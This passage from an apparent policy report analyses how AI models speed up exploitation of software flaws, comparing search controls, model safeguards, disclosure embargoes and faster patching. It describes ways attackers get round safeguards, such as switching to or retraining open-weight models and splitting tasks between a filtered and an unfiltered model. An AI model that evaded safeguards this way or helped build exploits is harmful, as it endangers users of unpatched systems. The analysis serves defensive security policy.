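| Who has to obey them | Users of one provider's search tool | Users of one provider's model, wherever their text comes from |
| Speed of change | About a day | Fast for classifiers and accounts; months for refusal training or data filtering |
| Cost to defenders | Late or missing news about new flaws | Blocked security work, and an application to get it unblocked |
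| How they fail | The user supplies the text or uses another search service | The safeguards misjudge the request or the person, or the user switches models |
| Direct evidence | None on attacks | Filters blocked every openly worded attempt in ExploitGym |

A model control covers more people than a search control, and it also carries over better to other companies' services. An OpenAI model keeps its trained refusals even when it uses Amazon's search index. Anthropic's access tiers also apply to customers who use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

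Search controls take effect faster than model controls only when the model controls need new training. Anthropic could improve its classifiers after release, and it can withdraw a customer's access at any time. By contrast, the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% in OpenAI's completion test came with a new model. Limiting a model's release works immediately, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

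The burdens these controls place on defenders are hard to compare directly. A seven-day lag in a search index delays every new advisory for everyone who relies on the index, including people who only want to know what to patch. Applying for Defense Access takes about two days but only has to be done once, and people who only patch don't need it. The model control is probably less of a burden for most organisations, but it can be a much greater one for a volunteer who wants to test an exploit.

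The largest difference is in what a determined attacker has left after a control works. If a search control blocks an advisory, the attacker pastes it in and keeps the same model. If safeguards block the model, the attacker has to use a different one. When both models receive the same information, the loss is

effect on an attacker who switches = S(controlled model) − S(best model outside the control)

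In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws with its filters off, while GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from China, exploited 4. An attacker forced to switch to GLM-5.1 would therefore lose roughly 116 of the 120 successes, or 97%. GLM-5.1 also refused 23 tasks, and its users could retrain it to attempt them. Even if it had succeeded at all 23, the attacker would lose roughly 93 successes, or 78%.

No equivalent figure exists for search, but the Windows results suggest that someone who already has the patch would lose little without it. On this evidence, safeguards on a strong model hinder a determined attacker far more than restrictions on its search tool do. The calculation assumes that the safeguards stop the attacker and that no better model is available without safeguards. The recorded attacks give reason to doubt the first assumption, and the second becomes less likely to hold over time.

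### PaperCut, exploit_agent and the May zero-day

| Case | Step a search control could have affected | Step a model control could have affected | What the attacker would still have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut | Looking up the disclosure, if Codex did so | Codex's part in writing, testing and using the exploits | The disclosure and a DeepSeek model |
| exploit_agent | None | The commercial models' part in comparing code and drafting exploits | The patches and local models |
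| May 2026 zero-day | At most, fetching the public source code | Finding the flaw and writing the exploit, if the model was a commercial one | The source code and any open-weight model |

A model control could have affected more steps than a search control in every case, but the PaperCut case shows why the ExploitGym result may be too encouraging. The attacker used Codex in late August, months after OpenAI's filters had blocked every attempt in the ExploitGym tests. The filters may have missed the attack, the attacker may have had an account with fewer restrictions, or DeepSeek may have written the exploits while Codex did only work that looked harmless. OpenAI's records could probably settle which explanation is right, and that would be more informative about safeguards than another benchmark.

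Controls on the commercial models would have worked better against exploit_agent than controls on search tools, because its own software fetched the patches. A system that sends a model every new patch and asks for an exploit produces a steady stream of similar requests, which a provider could detect and stop. The keys on the attacker's server show that the system could reach those models, but not that the models complied with its requests. If the providers had cancelled the keys, the operator would have had only the local models, and the published evidence doesn't show how capable those were.

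Controls on search could have done little about the May zero-day, because there was no disclosure to find. Safeguards might have stopped a commercial model from writing the exploit, but it would have been harder to stop the model from finding the flaw, because the maintainers of open-source code would also ask a model to look for logic errors in it.

The case also raises doubts about limited release. Mythos Preview was available only to Glasswing members at the time, so the criminals presumably used a weaker model. Their exploit got past a second login check, and exploit_agent targeted web applications. ExploitGym, by contrast, tests compiled programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel, where memory-handling errors are hard to exploit. Weaker models may do nearly as well as the best on simpler flaws. If so, an attacker who switched to a weaker model would lose much less than 97%, at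 least for the kinds of attack that investigators have mostly seen so far.

### How long the lead lasts

People who doubt the value of either kind of control cite open-weight models. Someone who runs one has no provider that can refuse a request, close an account or restrict a search. Two of the three attackers already had open-weight or other locally run models, and the third may have.

The reply is that people who use an open-weight model escape the rules but don't get the best model's abilities. ExploitGym strongly supports this for hard exploits, where GLM-5.1 succeeded 4 times and Mythos Preview 157 times. Controls on the strongest models therefore do little to stop attacks that an open-weight model can already carry out, but they can delay the rest until open-weight models catch up.

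There are three rough guides to the length of that delay:

- O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones in general ability, though their sources for this date from 2024.
- Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. That means between late November 2026 and late May 2027, or roughly seven and a half to thirteen and a half months after the model's announcement. "Widely available" could include commercial models with safeguards, so open-weight models might take longer.
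- GLM-5.1 also did worse on ExploitGym than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February and exploited 15 flaws. If GLM-5.1 was typical of the best open-weight models in May, they were at least three months behind. The score can't show how much further behind they were.

A lead of six to twelve months is a reasonable estimate, but the evidence for it is thin. The ExploitGym scores date from May, and newer open-weight models have come out since. On this estimate, the lead for abilities at the level of Mythos Preview would end between October 2026 and April 2027, so it may already be over. The lead for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would end between March and September 2027. Each new generation of models starts another lead if its developer keeps the weights private and the safeguards hold.

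A lead of six to twelve months is long compared with most patching times. In the fleet with an 87-day median, exposure to a flaw patched at the start of the lead would fall to 23% after six months and about 5% after twelve. By comparison, a seven-day lag in a search index lowered that fleet's exposure by five percentage points. But the lead helps only with flaws that defenders find and fix while it lasts. If a flaw is patched the day after open-weight models catch up, attackers will be able to study the patch with a model that no provider controls while almost every computer in the fleet still has the flaw.

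## Controls on disclosure and the speed of patching

Once a computer has the patch for a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw against it, whatever AI model or search tool they have. Software makers and researchers can therefore limit the harm without controlling any AI system, by keeping a flaw's details private until a fix is ready and by getting the fix onto computers sooner.

### Who knows what, and when

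In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and the two agree when to make the details public. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo and must keep it secret. This group often grows to include other companies that build the same code into their products and need time to prepare their own updates.

| Stage | Who knows about the flaw | What an outsider can learn |
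|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder and the maker | Usually nothing |
| Embargo | Also companies that build the code into their products | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Fix in a public repository (open-source software only) | Anyone who recognises the change as a security fix | The changed code |
| Release and advisory | Everyone | The patch, the affected versions and the severity |
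| Technical details | Everyone | How to trigger the flaw, sometimes with working code |

Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to produce a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the update. The deadline is meant to stop makers from leaving secret flaws unfixed. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one company had become 40% faster at responding over seven years and that another had doubled the regularity of its updates. Other pressures may have contributed to these changes, but the team had enforced its deadlines consistently, extending only 10 of 2,103.

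### A rumour of a flaw

Embargoes assume that outsiders can't do much without the details. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, questioned that assumption in August 2026, after someone privately reported a flaw in a web library written in OCaml. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted it and found several related flaws. In a post the next day, he wrote that knowing a flaw exists now matters more than having the fix.

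Willison (2026) drew attention to the note and agreed that open-source projects need new procedures, because such fast discovery seems incompatible with their embargo practices.

The finding is important, but the agents had more than a "rumour". Madhavapeddy told them which code to examine and what kind of problem to look for, which is close to the short descriptions in CyberGym. The test also covered only one flaw in one library, and the person running it already knew the answer.

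A better test would include a false rumour. A model that hears of a flaw may simply search harder, and it may find a different flaw from the one in the rumour. The value of the true information is then

effect of a rumour = S(true rumour) − S(false rumour)

If the difference is small, the attacker gains little from the rumour and could have found a flaw by searching without it. That would be bad for the software's security but would not be a reason to disclose less about flaws.

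Madhavapeddy also saw attempts to find the same kind of flaw on his own website about ten minutes after he publicly posted the proposed fix. He takes this as a sign that automated systems watch public repositories. He may be right, but scanners try common attacks on websites all the time, and a count of attempts from the preceding days would help to rule out coincidence. The attempts followed a public fix, not a rumour, and he had posted it to attract more reviewers, so the attempts provide little evidence about whether a strict embargo would have held.

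Another weakness of strict embargoes is that someone else may find the same flaw. The original report on the OCaml library came from a person using Claude Fable, and others could have used the same model on the same code. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a flaw in software that leading models examine heavily should now stay secret for less time. Her company works in offensive security, so it has reason to follow this closely, but she gives no rate of rediscovery.

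The best length for an embargo depends heavily on the rate at which attackers independently find the same flaws. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding a given flaw in any month. Over 90 days, they would find 27% of them. At 30% a month, they would find 66% over 90 days, but only 15% over two weeks. If models have raised the rate, shortening embargoes is better than abandoning them, because without an embargo attackers can start work before a patch is available.

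### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Project Zero had moved towards earlier announcements a year before Madhavapeddy's note. Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which the team names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. A phone maker that knows a fix is coming can plan for it. The aim is to shorten what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", the time between a fix in a shared component and its arrival in the products that contain it.

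In July 2025, when models were much weaker, Willis wrote that he expected the announcements not to help attackers, because the team would publish nothing that "would materially assist discovery". An attacker still learns almost nothing from a notice that someone has found a flaw in Windows, but a notice about a small library narrows the search far more. Even that notice doesn't give the location or type of the flaw, both of which Madhavapeddy's agents had.

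The trial was still running in November 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports from 2026, with a median of 42 days to a fix. These are the figures for some of the makers:

| Maker or project | Closed reports | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| FreeType (software for displaying fonts) | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 8 and 19 |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 7 to 31 |
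| Oracle | 5 | 36 |
| Apple | 11 | 20 to 73 |
| Samsung | 10 | 36 to 94 |
| Imagination (graphics chips) | 4 | 84 to 101 |

Another six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones. The median excludes these six and 44 newer reports that were still open, so it somewhat understates how long fixes took.

None of this shows whether the trial achieves its purpose of getting fixes to users sooner. For 46 of the 57 flaws, the page lists the date on which the first user's device received protection as "Unknown". For the other 11, that date was the day of the fix, mostly because the maker also supplies the finished product. The 46 include all four FreeType flaws, for which the date matters most. FreeType's developers can publish a fix within a day, and anyone can then study it, while products that include FreeType may stay vulnerable for months.

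Project Zero doesn't appear to have published an evaluation or a comparison with flaws it didn't announce early. The page doesn't show that any announcement led to an attack, but it doesn't track attacks.

### Holding back the details

Once a patch is out, the maker and the finder still have to decide how much to explain. The argument for saying little is that each extra detail helps someone who couldn't have worked it out. Tests of models support this. Models did worse in *Patch-to-PoC* without the programmer's explanation, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better in KEX-bench when it was given a proof of concept.

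But the same tests show how much attackers can learn from a patch. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the better model crashed the kernel with 39% of unexplained patches, and at that rate a model will succeed with many patches in a month. PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, says that a patch used to give defenders time because somebody had to spend hours reading code, and that trying now costs almost nothing. Attackers don't always wait for published exploits. Madhavapeddy cites marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, where the first attempted attack came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept.

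Defenders also need the details to recognise an attack in their logs, check whether somebody has already broken in, and decide what to patch first. That last decision has become much harder. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures of 570 flaws fixed in Microsoft's July release, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening* (Harper, 2026) gives the October total, and *Patching under AI pressure* (myITforum, 2026) gives about 1,093 for November.

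A vendor's summary of a flaw can be a poor substitute for the details. In *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), Zero Day Initiative complains that Microsoft listed the exploit maturity of a serious SharePoint flaw as "unknown", although the group had given Microsoft a working exploit. An administrator who relied on that label might have delayed the patch.

Attackers also have to choose which flaws to pursue. If the $15,700 that Anthropic spent on Windows exploits covered all 21 patches, it spent about $750 per patch. At that price, trying every flaw in the November release would cost about $800,000. A detailed advisory saves attackers money by showing which flaws are worth the effort. Defenders learn the same thing from it, and they have far more systems to look after.

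The effect of published exploit code is hard to measure from records of real attacks. Researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws that are easy to exploit, and attackers prefer those flaws too. Attacks would therefore be more common on flaws with public exploits even if nobody copied the code. A fair comparison needs flaws of similar severity and reach, some with public code and some without, and the dates of both the code and the first attack. In the PHP2Shell case, attempts multiplied after proofs of concept appeared, but news coverage also increased, and almost none of the early attempts worked.

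There is a reasonable case for delaying the release of a working exploit by a few weeks, since it most helps attackers with middling models and defenders can usually manage without it for a short time. The case for delaying the vulnerability's description is weak, because withholding it hurts every defender while attackers can still study the patch.

Some information about flaws now arrives late even though nobody is withholding it. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer. About three-quarters of them identified something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to the project's flaws in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so the project releases fixes before the flaws have numbers. A company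 that relies on the CVE catalogue to learn what to patch could be a month behind an attacker who reads the code.

### Shipping fixes sooner

Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla has responded by releasing small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. It sends out urgent fixes separately. If fixes are equally likely to be ready on any day, this cuts the average wait for the next small release from about 15 days to three or four. But Claude Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, 18 days before users could install the corrected version. Even with weekly releases, an attacker watching the repository would have had several days to use such an exploit.

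Developers can close the gap between a public fix and the finished update only by publishing both together. Madhavapeddy notes that Google is building very small updates into Chrome so that it can prioritize getting a fix to users over putting it in the public repository. Volunteers who maintain a library can't do this because they don't control the products that contain it. They can develop the fix in private, but then fewer people review it.

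Microsoft releases most fixes once a month, but nobody outside the company can read them beforehand, so the wait doesn't give attackers a patch to study. The danger is that someone finds the flaw independently in the meantime. For the most critical flaws and those already under attack, Microsoft releases the patch early or issues one that needs no restart. Restarts cause a good deal of delay. In the tightly managed fleet from the earlier example, the last forced restarts don't happen until day 11.

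Most companies are slower than that. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft found fewer than half of a sample of business computers had installed an update two weeks after its release. Schneier calls the record number of fixes a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That is true of finding and fixing flaws, but attackers can also study a fix to learn how to attack computers that haven't installed it.

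Fast patching also carries risks. Companies send an update to a few computers first because a faulty one can stop the business, and an update that reaches everyone within hours leaves no time to notice a mistake or malicious code inserted by an attacker. Makers of hosted services can do more of the patching for their customers. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, GitHub fixed a serious flaw in its own service within six hours of the report, while customers who ran GitHub's software on their own servers had to install the update themselves.

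### Deadlines for government agencies

The US government shortened its patching deadlines in June 2026. The old rules gave civilian agencies 15 days to fix flaws in internet-facing systems and roughly two weeks to fix any flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws, according to the patch-management company Automox. CISA (2026) replaced these rules with a directive that sets deadlines by risk. One reason it gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

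The deadline now depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The most dangerous combinations require action within three calendar days. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that many others allow two weeks and the least serious up to two months. Some flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. The directive therefore gives agencies more time for some flaws and less for others, which is sensible when a single month brings more than a thousand flaws.

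An agency can also meet the deadline by disabling the system or taking it off the internet. In the most urgent cases, it must check whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA's guidance calls for critical patches within 24 hours of a flaw's addition to the list.

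A three-day deadline may still be too long if it starts when CISA lists the flaw. Rapid7 found a median of five days from publication to listing, which would put the deadline on day 8, and the worldwide PaperCut campaign began on day 4. CISA also lists a flaw only after someone has used it. The directive works better where it sets a deadline for exposed systems without waiting for a known attack.

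It is too early to know how well agencies comply. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 rules required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise missed deadlines. The new directive doesn't bind private companies, though some will have to follow it under their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

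### Systems that can't be patched quickly

Medical devices and industrial controllers often can't be patched until scheduled maintenance. Other devices can get new software only from the manufacturer, which may be slow to supply it or may have stopped. Xiao and colleagues expect these systems to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

The most reliable protection in the meantime is to keep attackers from reaching the system. An owner can disconnect it from the internet, or put it on a separate network that only a few computers can contact. This works whichever model an attacker uses, but it fails if someone breaks into one of the permitted computers.

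Another option is virtual patching, in which a filter in front of the software blocks requests that would trigger the flaw. A reader commenting on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) lists this among Madhavapeddy's proposals. It can protect many websites within hours without changing their software. But whoever writes the filter needs the very details that a policy of withholding would keep from defenders. An attacker may also find a form of the attack that the filter doesn't recognise.

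### When a shorter patch window helps

The value of faster patching depends on when the attacks start. Suppose a company cuts the time it takes to install a patch from 14 days to three:

| First attack | Days at risk, patched on day 14 | Days at risk, patched on day 3 | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days before the patch (a zero-day) | 39 | 28 | 11 |
| Six hours after the patch | 13.75 | 2.75 | 11 |
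| Four days after the patch | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Thirty days after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faster patching removes all of the risk in the third case and most of it in the second. It shortens exposure to the zero-day by the same number of days, but the company has already been exposed for 25 days, and a skilled attacker needs only one. Faster patching still helps companies that the first group didn't target. In the case of the SharePoint flaw, three more groups exploited it after the patch came out.

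The situation in the table's last row used to be common. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 Mandiant analysis. At that pace, a company that patched within two weeks was safe from most n-day attacks and would have gained little by patching faster. If models let attackers start within hours, patching 11 days sooner removes 11 days of exposure. Better models therefore make fast patching more valuable. It works equally well against attackers who use open-weight models and those who never use AI.

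Faster patching does nothing about flaws that the maker hasn't heard of, or about stolen passwords. Xiao and colleagues favour reducing the number of exploitable flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and adding protections that make whole classes of exploit fail. These measures also protect computers whose owners patch late, but rewriting old software takes years, and a new language would not have prevented a logic error like the one behind the May zero-day.
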